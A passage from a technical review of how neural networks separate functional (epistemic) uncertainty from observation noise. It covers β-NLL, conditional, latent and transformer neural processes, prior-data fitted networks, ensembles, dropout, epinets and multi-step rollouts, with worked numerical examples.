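Networks trained on a single dataset have a further fault, which Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trace to the gradient of the loss. Gradient descent moves the mean in proportion to

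(μ − y)/σ²

so a large predicted variance weakens the correction of the mean. If the variance is large because the measurements are noisy, this is desirable, since noisy points should count for less. But early in training the variance may be large only because the network has not yet fitted the curve.

Their example is the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best fit in 100,000 updates, while one trained on the NLL still fit poorly after ten million. The NLL network began with roughly the best straight line and a variance that matched the residuals. Then one stretch of the curve began to fit, the predicted variance there fell, and the points in that stretch gained weight relative to the rest.

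In a well-fitted stretch, the variance can fall to the true noise level of 0.0001. Where the mean stays flat at zero, the best variance is about 0.08, the average square of the curve. An error of a given size therefore has about 800 times less influence on the mean there than in the well-fitted stretch. Anyone who read the predicted variance in the flat region as observation noise would infer a standard deviation of 0.28 instead of 0.01.

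On a dataset of a sliding object's motion, Seitzer and colleagues found that the NLL network assigned high uncertainty to some of the points and so essentially ignored them. These points recorded the physical interactions that mattered most.

Better optimization does not help if the network cannot resolve the curve from its data. *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (Sharma, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies the sum of a slow and a fast wave, sin(10c) + sin(75c), with a noise variance of 0.01. A predicted mean that follows only the slow wave has an average squared error of 0.5 against the noiseless curve. Adding the noise variance gives a best constant variance of 0.51.

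Sharma and colleagues compared Gaussian regression with conditional flow models, which turn random draws into samples of the outcome. Both kinds of model predicted too much variance when underfitted. The Gaussian model's predictions formed a bell curve around the smoothed mean, while more of the flow model's samples fell near the crests and troughs, where the data lie. As a result, the flow model's intervals stayed approximately calibrated, but the Gaussian model's did not. The 75% interval of a normal distribution with variance 0.51 around the slow wave would contain only about 61% of the measurements, and its 95% interval would contain nearly all of them.

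### β-NLL and its successors

Seitzer and colleagues propose a loss called β-NLL, which multiplies each point's NLL by σ^(2β) and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient on the mean becomes

(μ − y)/σ^(2−2β)

At β = 0, this is the original gradient, and at β = 1, it is the gradient of squared error. In the sine example, the 800-fold imbalance falls to 28-fold at the recommended value of β = 0.5 and disappears at β = 1. β-NLL changes how training proceeds but leaves the best mean and variance at each input unchanged, so the variance has the same meaning as before.

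Even at β = 1, errors in the variance can affect the mean through layers that the two outputs share. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, therefore multiply the gradient on the mean by σ² and stop the gradient of the variance from reaching the shared layers. The mean then trains exactly as it would in a network with no variance output, so adding the variance output cannot make the mean less accurate. However, the shared layers may discard information that is useful only for predicting the variance.

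Another successor has the network output the normal distribution's natural parameters, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), from which the mean and variance can be computed. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In a test on particle-physics data without noise, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that training with the ordinary NLL was the most accurate, followed by squared error and then the natural parameters. The ordinary NLL therefore does not always make the predicted mean less accurate.

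In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) generally did not see the gradient fault in experiments on molecules, images and tables. They suspect that earlier researchers stopped training when the validation NLL was best, before the mean had converged. Stopping early may explain some failures on real data, but it cannot explain the sine example, which ran for ten million updates.

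The main problem in their experiments was overfitting. A large network can fit every training point exactly, including the noise. The residuals are then zero, and the loss keeps falling as the predicted variance shrinks towards zero, as in the simplest case, shown in the first row of the table above. The shrunken variances were often still in the correct order across inputs, and multiplying them all by one constant, chosen on held-out data, restored their scale.

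Jordahn and colleagues prefer to train the mean alone, freeze it, and then fit the variance to its errors on held-out data. They model the variance with linear functions of the network's intermediate layers. This method matched or beat the jointly trained networks on most tasks, although β-NLL did better on California house prices. For one molecular property, 200 held-out points were enough for it to beat the joint methods.

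A variance fitted to held-out data includes the error in the fitted function as well as the noise, so it is closer to a total predictive variance, at least for inputs that resemble the held-out ones. In the weighing example, the mean squared difference between a new reading and the average of nine earlier ones is 1 + 1/9, or 1.11, compared with 0.89 for the nine readings themselves.

*Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) also attributes overconfidence to the reuse of training data. It tested β-NLL and a loss adapted from that of Stirn and colleagues on networks that infer the parameters of a simulator. Networks trained with either loss remained overconfident because both losses still fit the variance to the residuals of a mean trained on the same data. β-NLL improved test log-likelihood by less than a tenth as much as cross-fitting did.

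Researchers still regularly used these losses in 2026. *Halo* (2026) uses β-NLL to improve point forecasts of time series, and *CAAL* (2026) uses β-NLL, the faithful loss and natural parameters as baselines for atmospheric data. In *HybridFlow*, Van Katwyk and Bergen (2025) argue that β-NLL remains unstable and that any joint loss for mean and variance risks miscalibration. They train a separate generative model for the noise instead.

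### Conditional neural processes

Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, introduced a network that trains on many functions and adapts to a new one without further training. A conditional neural process (CNP) makes a prediction in three steps:

1. An encoder network h turns each context pair into a vector, rᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ). In their one-dimensional regression tests, the vector has 128 entries.
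2. The model averages these vectors into a single vector r.
3. A decoder network takes r and a target input x and outputs μ and σ² for that target.

In each training step, the trainer draws a function, picks a random subset of its points as context and lowers the NLL on the target points. The average does not depend on the order of the context points. The computation needed to predict m targets from n context points grows as n + m, compared with (n + m)³ for an exact Gaussian process.

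In one test, the function was an image of a handwritten digit, which maps a pixel's position to its brightness. Given one uninformative pixel at the edge, the model predicted the average of all the digits, and its predictions approached the true image as it received more pixels. Each pixel of a given image has one fixed brightness, so the predicted variance reflects functional uncertainty. Garnelo and colleagues could therefore reveal the pixel with the highest predicted variance next. With noisy measurements, the same rule could keep choosing an input where only the noise is large.

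The averaging step limits how well a CNP can represent functional uncertainty, because an average does not show how many vectors went into it. Duplicating every context pair leaves r and the predicted variance unchanged. In the weighing example, one reading of 0.5 and nine readings of exactly 0.5 would give the same prediction, although the correct variances are 1.5 and 1.1. Real readings scatter, and the network can get some information from the scatter, but it never receives the count directly. *Exploring Convolutional Neural Processes for Weather Downscaling* (2026) also notes that a single vector may be too small to describe a function with rich spatial structure.

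A CNP also cannot draw coherent functions. Given the context, it treats the targets as independent:

p(y₁, …, yₘ) = p(y₁) p(y₂) ⋯ p(yₘ)

Suppose the measurements are noiseless and the model predicts N(0, 1) at two neighbouring inputs. A smooth function has almost the same value at both, but the difference between two independent draws has a variance of 2. A curve drawn this way is jagged even if each prediction is perfect. Thompson sampling needs a draw of the whole function, so it cannot use these draws directly. One remedy is to add a random latent variable that all the targets share.

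The independence assumption also conflicts with the way a CNP updates. Under this assumption, one measurement provides no information about another, yet adding the first to the context changes the prediction for the second. Young (2026), in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, measures this conflict by the KL divergence between the predictions after and before the addition. For a CNP with bounded encodings and a smooth decoder, this divergence is at most of order 1/n² for n context points. If all constants equal 1, the bound is 0.125 nats at n = 3 and about 0.0002 nats at n = 100.

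Young concludes that the inconsistency is negligible beyond about fifty context points. But a small gap does not mean that the updates are correct, since a model that ignored new data would have no gap. One new point moves an average of n points by order 1/n, whatever the encoder has learned. The exact Bayesian prediction for the next weighing also moves by order 1/n, so it has a gap of the same order.

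### Transformer neural processes

Nguyen and Grover (2022), in *Transformer Neural Processes*, replace the plain average with a transformer. Its attention layers compute weighted averages of the context, with weights that depend on the target, so a prediction can draw mainly on the relevant points. Each context pair enters as one token, and each target enters as its input x with a zero in place of the unknown y. The model has no positional encodings, so the order of the context does not matter. There are three versions:

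- **Diagonal (TNP-D).** Each target's prediction depends only on the context and its own input. The output is a separate mean and variance for each target, as in a CNP.
- **Full covariance (TNP-ND).** Further attention layers let the targets exchange information. The output is one joint normal distribution with a covariance for each pair of targets.
- **Autoregressive (TNP-A).** The model predicts the targets in sequence, and each prediction also depends on the values of the earlier targets. Each step outputs a normal distribution, but the joint distribution need not be normal.

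TNP-ND and TNP-A model correlations between targets, but TNP-D does not. Drawing a function from TNP-A requires a multi-step rollout, in which one samples each target in turn and adds the sampled value to the sequence before sampling the next. The result depends on the order of the targets, so Nguyen and Grover average the predictions over several random orders.

TNP-ND has a less obvious problem with order. For each target the network outputs a vector, and it collects these vectors as the rows of a matrix H. It then sets the entries of HHᵀ above the diagonal to zero to obtain L, and uses LLᵀ as the covariance matrix. Two targets at the same input have the same vector. If a is its squared length, the rows of L are (a, 0) and (a, a), which gives

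variances a² and 2a², covariance a²

The two targets are identical but get different variances. Subtracting the covariance from each variance to find the noise variance would give 0 for the first and a² for the second. Nguyen and Grover say this version handles any order of the targets consistently, but the formula for L does not. They also describe an alternative that adds a diagonal matrix to a low-rank one. If each row of the low-rank factor depends only on its target's vector, two identical targets get the same variance, and their covariance is that variance minus the diagonal part. Functional variance plus independent noise should have this form.

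They trained the models on functions from Gaussian processes with a squared exponential kernel and tested them on functions from that kernel and from others. The scores are log-likelihoods of the targets, so higher is better:

| Model | Correlations between targets | Squared exponential | Matérn 5/2 | Periodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNP | No | 0.26 | 0.04 | −1.40 |
| TNP-D | No | 1.39 | 0.95 | −3.53 |
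| TNP-ND | Yes | 1.46 | 1.02 | −4.13 |
| TNP-A | Yes | 1.63 | 1.21 | −2.26 |

On the kernel used in training, TNP-D achieves most of the improvement over the CNP, although it also predicts the targets independently. The CNP therefore scores low mainly because it fits poorly. Modelling correlations raises the score by at most another 0.24. On periodic functions, which are unlike the training functions, all three transformers score worse than the CNP. A sharper learned prior lowers the score more when it is wrong, and modelling correlations does not prevent this.

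### Prior-data fitted networks

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard PFN, which is close to TNP-D in design, in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. The modeller can specify the prior by writing a program that generates the synthetic datasets. They prove that the average training loss equals the expected KL divergence from the exact Bayesian predictive distribution to the network's output, plus a constant. This result extends the argument for training on many functions with the Gaussian loss, which covered only the mean and variance, to the whole distribution.

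A PFN divides the range of y into bins and outputs a probability for each, as a classifier does for its classes. This lets it represent distributions of any shape, including skewed ones and ones with two separate peaks, which a single mean and variance cannot capture. Müller and colleagues choose the boundaries so that every bin is equally likely under the prior, and replace the outermost bins with half-normal tails if y is unbounded.

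Equally likely bins are wider where outcomes are rarer. With 100 bins and a standard normal prior, a bin at the centre is 0.025 wide, while the bin between the 98th and 99th percentiles is 0.27 wide. The prediction is therefore coarsest for extreme values, which matter most to an agent searching for a maximum.

In tests on Gaussian processes with a known kernel, the PFN's means and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the kernel's settings were unknown, its predictions were closer to the correct ones than those of the two usual approximations, and it was at least 200 times faster. But each prediction depends only on the dataset and one query, so the PFN predicts only marginals. Its bins also describe the sum of functional uncertainty and noise.

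Current tabular foundation models, which are large PFNs that make predictions for a new table without further training, keep this design. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared one of them, TabPFN v2.5, with Gaussian processes at default settings. In TabPFN, the rows to be predicted attend to the training rows but not to each other, so its predictions do not include correlations between those rows.

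The comparison used an interval score that adds the width of the 95% interval to a penalty for measurements outside it, so lower is better. Neither TabPFN nor the Gaussian process was better throughout. With 400 training points in ten dimensions and the higher of two noise levels, TabPFN scored 0.57 on the Rosenbrock function and the Gaussian process scored 1.62. On the Griewank function, TabPFN scored 0.54 and the Gaussian process 0.26. The Gaussian process more often did better with few data, but it could also be badly overconfident. On a buckling problem with 40 points and little noise, it scored 1.57, of which 1.52 was the penalty for misses, while TabPFN scored 0.66, almost all of which was interval width.

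The noise level in these tests is known, so we can calculate how much of an interval's width is due to noise. On a wing-weight function with 400 points and a noise standard deviation of 0.05 (relative to the spread of the outcomes), noise alone would give a 95% interval a width of 0.196, and TabPFN's intervals averaged 0.224. With a noise standard deviation of 0.005, noise alone would give a width of 0.020. TabPFN's intervals contained almost every outcome but were 0.082 wide, so most of their width did not come from noise.

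## Networks with random latent variables or random weights

A network can represent functional uncertainty directly if it contains a random quantity that stays the same for all predictions about one function. Each value of that quantity gives one plausible function, and the spread of these functions at an input is the functional variance. The random quantity can be a short code given to the network as an extra input, or the network's own weights. But training doesn't guarantee that the predictions depend on the code. If the model redraws the code for every measurement, the code represents observation noise.

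### The latent neural process

Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Processes*, added a random code to the conditional neural process (CNP). They write the unknown function as F(x) = g(x, z), where g is a neural network called the decoder and z is a vector of random numbers. Once z has a value, g is an ordinary function of x, so all the uncertainty about F comes from z. The joint distribution of n measurements is

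p(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ p(z) ∏ N(yᵢ | g(xᵢ, z), σ²) dz

where p(z) is a standard normal distribution. This is de Finetti's mixture with z in the role of θ, so the model can represent correlations between measurements.

As in a CNP, an encoder turns each context pair into a vector and the model averages the vectors. The average determines the mean and variance of a normal distribution for z, written q(z|C) for a context C. To draw a function, one samples z once and evaluates g(x, z) at as many inputs as needed. In one-dimensional tests, curves drawn after one context point differed widely from each other away from that point, while those drawn after 100 points stayed close to the true function. Thompson sampling can use these curves directly.

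For a fixed context, the joint prediction does not depend on the order of the targets, and dropping one target leaves the predictions for the others unchanged. Kim, Mnih and colleagues (2019) point out in *Attentive Neural Processes* that this consistency does not extend to the context. If sampled outputs are added to the context, the predictions for the remaining targets may differ from those of a single joint draw. The same trained model can therefore give one functional variance when z is held fixed and another in a multi-step rollout.

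### Training with a lower bound

The integral over z has no closed form because the decoder is nonlinear. Garnelo and colleagues therefore maximize an evidence lower bound, a quantity that cannot exceed the log probability of the targets:

E[Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)] − KL(q(z|C,T) ‖ q(z|C))

The average is over codes z drawn from q(z|C,T), the encoder's distribution given both the context C and the targets T. In each training step, the trainer picks a function, divides its points into context and targets, draws z from this distribution and scores the decoder's predictions. The KL divergence penalizes any difference between q(z|C,T) and q(z|C), the distribution available at test time. A conditional variational autoencoder instead penalizes the distance from a standard normal distribution, as *Global Convolutional Neural Processes* (2021) notes. Garnelo and colleagues use the encoder's q(z|C) as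 the prior because the exact distribution of z given the context is intractable.

A latent code that works has a positive KL term. In the weighing example with no context, nine target readings, and a z that encodes the unknown weight exactly, the average KL is ½ ln 10, or 1.15 nats, which is the information that nine readings give about the weight. A value of zero would mean that the readings had not changed the model's distribution over z.

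### Computing the split from samples

The law of total variance gives a simple procedure for a trained model:

1. Draw several codes from q(z|C).
2. Decode each one at the input x to get a mean and a noise variance.
3. Take the variance of the means as the functional variance and the average of the noise variances as the observation noise. Their sum is the total predictive variance.

Suppose three codes give means of 1, 2 and 3, each with a noise variance of 0.5. The means average 2, so the functional variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67, and the total is 1.17. Dividing by 3 treats the three functions as the only plausible ones. If they are a random sample from many, dividing by 2 instead removes the bias and gives a functional variance of 1. With 100 draws, the two estimates differ by 1%.

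The same draws also give the covariance between the function values at two inputs. If the three functions have means of 2, 4 and 6 at a second input, the covariance is 1.33, so a measurement at one input would help predict the value at the other.

Now suppose the decoder outputs a mean of 2 and a noise variance of 1.17 for every z. The mean and total variance are the same as before, but the functional variance is zero. Thompson sampling would draw the same function every time and stop exploring.

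### Why the code can become inactive

Variational autoencoders, which train with a similar bound, have the same problem. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes posterior collapse as a state in which the distribution of the latent variable equals its prior whatever the data, and notes that it often occurs with flexible decoders. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) explains it with an identity that also applies to neural processes. The bound equals

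log p(T|C) − KL(q(z|C,T) ‖ p(z|C,T))

where p(T|C) is the model's joint prediction for the targets and p(z|C,T) is the exact distribution of z under the model. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second rewards an encoder that correctly infers z, whatever part z plays in the decoder. Neither requires z to explain any of the variation in y. With one target per function, a sufficiently flexible decoder loses nothing by ignoring z, because a single prediction fits every split.

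With several targets, ignoring z does lower the first term. In the weighing example, the loss over ten readings is the gap between one-step and multi-step prediction, which is 2.27 nats at the start and 0.13 nats after nine readings. But an inactive code has an advantage, because its exact distribution is the prior, which the encoder can match perfectly. After nine readings, an inactive code scores better than an active one if the active code's encoder error exceeds 0.13 nats. Collapse is therefore more likely when the contexts already determine most of the function.

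Many later designs include a deterministic path that bypasses z and carries a summary of the context to the decoder. Garnelo and colleagues left it out because it makes the role of z unclear. With this path, the decoder can predict the right mean and variance for each target without z, and needs z only for the correlations between targets.

Kim and colleagues used both paths and tracked the KL term on functions drawn from a Gaussian process. When every function had the same kernel, the KL of their best attention model quickly fell to zero, and they inferred that the deterministic path was sufficient for accurate predictions. But even with a fixed kernel, the function remains uncertain between widely spaced context points, and z should have carried that uncertainty. The contexts had 3 to 100 points in a range of less than seven length scales, so most of them left little uncertainty about the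 function. When the kernel varied from function to function, the KL stayed above zero.

*Uncertainty in Neural Processes* (Naderiparizi, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) studied the problem in image completion, where all the uncertainty is functional, as in the CNP's test on digits. For example, if a few pixels of a handwritten digit rule out 1, 5 and 6, a good model should draw clear examples of all the other digits.

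They found that a deterministic path generally made the samples less diverse when the context was small. If the decoder also learned the noise variance, models with this path tended to end up with large noise and a narrow distribution for z, which meant that functional uncertainty had moved into the noise output. Naderiparizi and colleagues report that this agrees with *Empirical Evaluation of Neural Process Objectives* (2018), a workshop paper that compared training objectives and model designs. *Meta-learning Amidst Heterogeneity and Ambiguity* (2021) also cites evidence that neural processes with a deterministic path have difficulty capturing the variability of functions. Even when the noise level was fixed, samples from a non-attentive model with a deterministic path were still too alike.

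Their likelihood scores are weaker evidence than the samples. The attentive model scored 0.55 per pixel on handwritten digits and the plain latent model scored 0.96. But the attentive model's noise standard deviation was fixed at 0.2, which limits its score to 0.69 even if its predicted mean is perfect, while the plain model learned its noise level.

Developers often set a minimum for the decoded standard deviation, which also distorts the noise estimate. Kim and colleagues used a minimum of 0.1 on data whose true noise standard deviation was 0.02, so the noise variance their model predicted was always at least 25 times too large. *Latent NPFs*, a chapter of an online tutorial on neural processes, says that the 2018 workshop paper recommended such minimums because they consistently improved the attentive model. According to the tutorial, the minimums lack a conceptual justification, and the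 improvement suggests flaws in the models or their training.

### Repairs to the latent neural process

Naderiparizi and colleagues removed the deterministic path, took the maximum of the encoded vectors instead of their average, and allowed q(z|C) to be a mixture with several peaks. Taking the maximum raised the score on digits from 0.96 to 1.07. Adding the mixture lowered it to 0.99, so the main evidence for the mixture is its sharper and more varied samples. In the model with the maximum, the entropy of q(z|C) kept falling as contexts grew, even beyond the largest size used in training. But a maximum, like an average, does not change when every context pair is duplicated. The image tests never repeated an input, so they do not show whether the model can count repeated noisy measurements.

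Another repair changes the objective. *Latent NPFs* compares the lower bound with an approximate maximum-likelihood method that draws L codes from q(z|C) and maximizes

log [(1/L) Σₗ ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, zₗ)]

The product is inside the average, so each code must explain all the targets together, and the objective does not penalize an inaccurate encoder. In the tutorial's experiments, models trained with the lower bound sometimes collapsed and represented all their uncertainty as noise, while models trained this way mostly did not. However, good results require about 20 draws per training step, and computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of draws.

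*Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which maps forest biomass from satellite laser measurements, keeps the lower bound but gradually increases the weight of the KL term over the first ten passes through the data. This lets the encoder put information into z before the penalty reaches full strength. The change makes collapse less likely early in training but doesn't remove its cause, because the objective is the usual one after those ten passes.

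A plain latent neural process often fails to fit its own context points and models the error as observation noise. The attentive neural process of Kim and colleagues greatly improves the fit by giving each target its own attention weights over the context points, as later transformer versions also do. Kim and colleagues kept this target-specific attention out of the latent path so that all targets would still share the same z. But attention also strengthens the deterministic path, and *Latent NPFs* found that the attentive model collapsed more readily than the plain one.

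The convolutional version replaces the single code with a random value at every position on a grid, and a convolutional network turns these values into a function. It has no deterministic path, so all information about the context passes through the random values. In the tutorial, its samples looked much like those of the true Gaussian process and varied more than the attentive model's. Training it by maximum likelihood also gave better uncertainty estimates than training it with the lower bound.

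*Bootstrapping Neural Processes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2020) obtains different functions by resampling the context. The model predicts the context outputs from resampled pairs, samples the resulting errors with replacement, and adds them to its predictions to make several artificial contexts. It then decodes a function from each artificial context combined with the original one. This requires two passes through the network.

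With a single context point, there is only one pair and one error to resample, so all the artificial contexts are identical and the functions agree in the case where they should differ most. Bootstrapping the average in the weighing example has the same problem. The average bootstrap variance after n readings is (n − 1)/n², which is 0 after one reading and 0.099 after nine, while the correct functional variances are 0.5 and 0.1. The training loss is also weak because it averages the functions' predictions separately for each target. It therefore scores only marginal predictions and does not reward disagreement between functions more than a larger noise output.

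**Martingale posteriors.** *Martingale Posterior Neural Processes* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2023) generates imaginary context points instead. A network turns random numbers and the real context into a set of imagined observations, and adding each set to the real context gives one function. As in a multi-step rollout, the functions differ because the imagined data differ, but the network generates all the imagined points together, and its architecture makes them exchangeable. The loss multiplies the predictions for all the points before averaging over sets, so it scores the predictions jointly.

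The decoder can also ignore these imagined points, so Lee, Yun and colleagues added a loss term that requires good predictions from the imagined points alone. Generating raw input–output pairs still worked poorly because the decoder ignored meaningless inputs, so the final model generates encoded vectors instead. The bootstrapped model also needed an extra loss term to stop its decoder from ignoring the resampled contexts early in training. Replacing z with another source of randomness therefore does not by itself prevent collapse.

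The 2023 paper compared the versions on curves from a Gaussian process and on predator and prey populations. The population models were trained on simulations, and the last column shows their results on real records of hares and lynxes. The scores are log-likelihoods of the targets, so higher is better.

| Model | Gaussian process curves | Simulated populations | Real populations |
|---|---|---|---|
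| CNP | 0.515 | 0.035 | −3.20 |
| Latent neural process | 0.498 | −0.115 | −3.14 |
| Bootstrapped | 0.588 | 0.274 | −3.05 |
| Martingale posterior | 0.675 | 0.375 | −3.09 |
| Attentive CNP | 0.847 | 1.615 | −6.41 |
| Attentive latent | 0.850 | 1.830 | −4.85 |
| Attentive bootstrapped | 0.846 | 1.797 | −3.60 |
| Attentive martingale posterior | 0.881 | 1.835 | −5.07 |

Adding a latent code to the CNP did not raise its score on the Gaussian process curves. The martingale version had the highest score in both groups on data like the training data, but the bootstrapped version did better on the real records. Every attentive model did worse on those records than every other model. Lee, Yun and colleagues call such a mismatch between model and data an open problem for their method.

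Recent work also replaces the code with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce a sample of the outcomes. In *Neural Bridge Processes*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the training states in these steps depend on the inputs, and report better predictions than an ordinary diffusion process without losing sample diversity or calibration. The model samples the outputs for one function together, so it can represent their correlations, but it samples measurements and has no separate noise output. If the training data are noisy, an agent would need to compare repeated outputs at the same input to separate functional variance from noise.

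### Global and local latent variables

A model draws a global latent variable once per function and a local latent variable afresh for each observation. Suppose the decoder returns g(x, z) = z, where z is standard normal, and the added noise has variance 0.25. If z is global, two measurements of the same function share it, so the functional variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, as in model B. If z is local, the measurements are independent, so the functional variance is zero and the noise variance is 1.25. The network and its prediction for a single measurement are the same in both cases.

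| Model | Random quantity | When the model draws it | What its spread represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent neural process | Code z | Once per function | Functional uncertainty |
| Convolutional version | Values on a grid | Once per function | Functional uncertainty |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | Code z | For each output | Observation noise |
| Bayesian network with latent inputs | Weights | Once per function | Functional uncertainty |
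| Bayesian network with latent inputs | Input z | For each observation | Observation noise |

The convolutional version has a separate random value at each position, but it still represents functional uncertainty because two measurements at one position share the same values. *The Functional Neural Process* (2019) is harder to classify because it has no global latent variable, but its local ones are linked through a graph of dependencies and can be correlated across observations. The covariance between two measurements at the same input still gives the functional variance.

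Wang and van Hoof (2020), in *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Neural Processes with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, give their decoder both a global code and a local code for each target. The distribution of the local code depends on the global code and the target's input. Splitting the variance requires drawing many local codes for each global code, averaging the predictions over them, and then comparing the means across global codes. The lower bound has a separate KL term for each code, and either code could become inactive.

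*Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) tested the local and global paths separately in image classification. Accuracy was 91.1% and calibration error 0.016 with only the local path, and 90.4% and 0.046 with only the global path. The two paths detected unfamiliar images almost equally well. These results show that local codes can improve predictions for single labels, but the experiment did not test whether the two paths separate functional uncertainty from observation noise.

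### Bayesian networks with latent inputs

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, combine such a network with a local latent variable:

y = f(x, z; W) + ε

The weights W are the same for every observation, while the latent input z and the normal noise ε are drawn again for each one. Because z passes through the network, the noise distribution can depend on x or have several peaks. The spread of W is functional uncertainty, and z and ε together produce the observation noise. In terms of the additive model, the underlying function is the average of f(x, z; W) over z.

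With W in place of f, the law of total variance gives

Var(y) = Var_W(E[y|W]) + E_W[Var(y|W)]

The inner mean and variance are over z and ε with the weights fixed, so the calculation needs several samples of z and ε for each draw of the weights. Suppose that two draws of the weights are equally likely. The first gives outputs of 0 and 4 for two equally likely values of z, and the second gives 2 and 6. Ignoring ε, the means are 2 and 4, so the functional variance is 1. The noise variance is 4 for each draw of the weights, so the total variance is 5. The procedure for a latent neural process treats every draw of z as a different function, so applying it here would wrongly count all 5 as functional.

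Depeweg and colleagues also split the entropy, written H:

H(y) = I(y; W) + E_W[H(y|W)]

The last term is the average entropy that would remain in y if the weights were known. The first term is the mutual information between the measurement and the weights, which is how much measuring y at this input is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. This makes it a natural score for choosing what to measure next.

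The entropy and variance splits can give different results. Suppose two equally likely weight settings both predict a mean of 0, with normal noise of variance 1 in one and 9 in the other. The functional variance is zero and the average noise variance is 5. The mutual information is about 0.19 nats, because a measurement helps show which noise level is right. Both splits treat uncertainty about the mean function as epistemic, but only the entropy split also includes uncertainty about the noise.

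Variance and entropy also respond differently to noise with several peaks. In one test problem, y equals 10 sin(x) or 10 cos(x) with equal probability, plus normal noise with variance 1. At x = 0 the peaks are 10 apart and the noise variance is 26. Moving the peaks further apart would raise the variance without limit, but the entropy would never exceed that of a single peak by more than ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

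The same model and data can also give different splits, depending on how one approximates the distribution of the weights. Exact inference is not feasible, so Depeweg and colleagues fit independent normal distributions to all the weights and latent inputs by minimizing a divergence with an adjustable parameter α. The split resembled that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampling method that they treat as the gold standard, when α was 1, but not when it was 0.5 or 0 (standard variational inference). They used α = 1 and then applied the variance split to control problems.

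### Ensembles, dropout and epinets

A deep ensemble is several networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Each member is one function, and the variance splits as it does for codes, with members in place of draws of z. Training compute and storage grow in proportion to the number of members. On Gaussian process curves, Lee, Lee and colleagues found that an ensemble of CNPs scored 0.521, compared with 0.448 for one CNP and 0.526 for their bootstrapped model. When the noise had heavy tails, the scores were −1.13, −1.53 and −0.63, in the same order.

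The members differ because training reached different solutions, and these differences need not reflect how much the data leave undetermined. In the weighing example, a model with one adjustable number converges to the average reading from any starting value. An ensemble of such models therefore has zero functional variance after a single reading, although the correct variance is 0.5. Large networks have many possible solutions, and their predictions do differ, but members with the same architecture and data can share the same errors. Such shared errors made the ensemble in the experiments of Johnson and colleagues confident about wrong probabilities.

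Adding the right randomness to the training problem can fix this. Each member draws its own prior guess from N(0, 1) and adds fresh N(0, 1) noise to each of its n readings. If each member then averages its guess and its noisy readings with equal weights, the variance between members is 1/(n + 1), which is exactly the Bayesian posterior variance. For large networks, the same approach is only approximate.

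Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. If this continues during prediction, each selection gives a different function. The selection must stay fixed across inputs within each function, because changing it for every prediction would produce incoherent curves. The method needs only one trained network, but each function requires a separate pass. The spread of the functions depends heavily on the chosen dropout rate. For example, if a model has a single weight and keeps it with probability 0.9, training leads the model to predict the average reading when the weight is present and 0 when it is absent. With an average of 2, the variance is 0.36 after both nine and 99 readings, although the correct functional variance falls from 0.1 to 0.01. With an average of 0, the functions are always identical. The spread shrinks with more data only if the modeller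 adjusts the dropout rate.

Epinets, which Osband and colleagues introduced in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, are an alternative to ensembles that requires less computation. An epinet is a small network that takes a large base network's internal features and a random index as inputs, and its output is added to the base prediction. Each index, held fixed across inputs, defines one function. A fixed random network within the epinet makes these functions differ before training. A trainable part learns to cancel the differences where there are data, but they can persist elsewhere. Evaluating many functions at an input takes only one pass through the base network, plus a small extra pass for each function. But if the base features are the same for an unfamiliar input and a familiar one, and the epinet receives nothing else about the input, every function gives the two the same prediction, so the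 epinet's estimate of functional uncertainty is also the same for both.

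## Recovering functional uncertainty from a deterministic predictor

Ensembles, latent codes and epinets build functional uncertainty into the network, but many networks have no such component. TabPFN, for example, returns one fixed distribution for the next measurement, and that distribution is consistent with any split of its variance between functional uncertainty and observation noise. Recovering the functional part requires further information, which can come from the network's response to new readings, repeated real measurements, a simulator that records the true function, or an assumed family of distributions.

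### Rollouts and the martingale condition

A multi-step rollout starts from n real readings and draws N simulated readings at an input x, adding each to the context before drawing the next. Its result is either the average of the simulated readings or the network's final predicted mean. The variance of this result across many rollouts estimates the functional variance.

The weighing example shows why this works. After k readings, a new one moves the estimated weight by 1/(k + 2) of the gap between the reading and its prediction. The variance of that move is

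1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) = 1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2)

The moves in the predicted mean are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and most of the terms in the sum cancel. After N simulated readings, the predicted mean has a variance of 1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + N + 1), which approaches the functional variance, 1/(n + 1), as N grows. With nine real readings, the functional variance is 0.1. After ten simulated readings, the variance of the final predicted mean is 0.05, while the variance of the average of the simulated readings is 0.2 because that average still contains noise. After 990 simulated readings, the two variances are 0.099 and 0.101.

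This calculation relies on the martingale condition. Let Pₖ(A) be the probability that the model assigns, after k readings, to the next reading falling in a set A. The condition is

E[Pₖ₊₁(A) | first k readings] = Pₖ(A)

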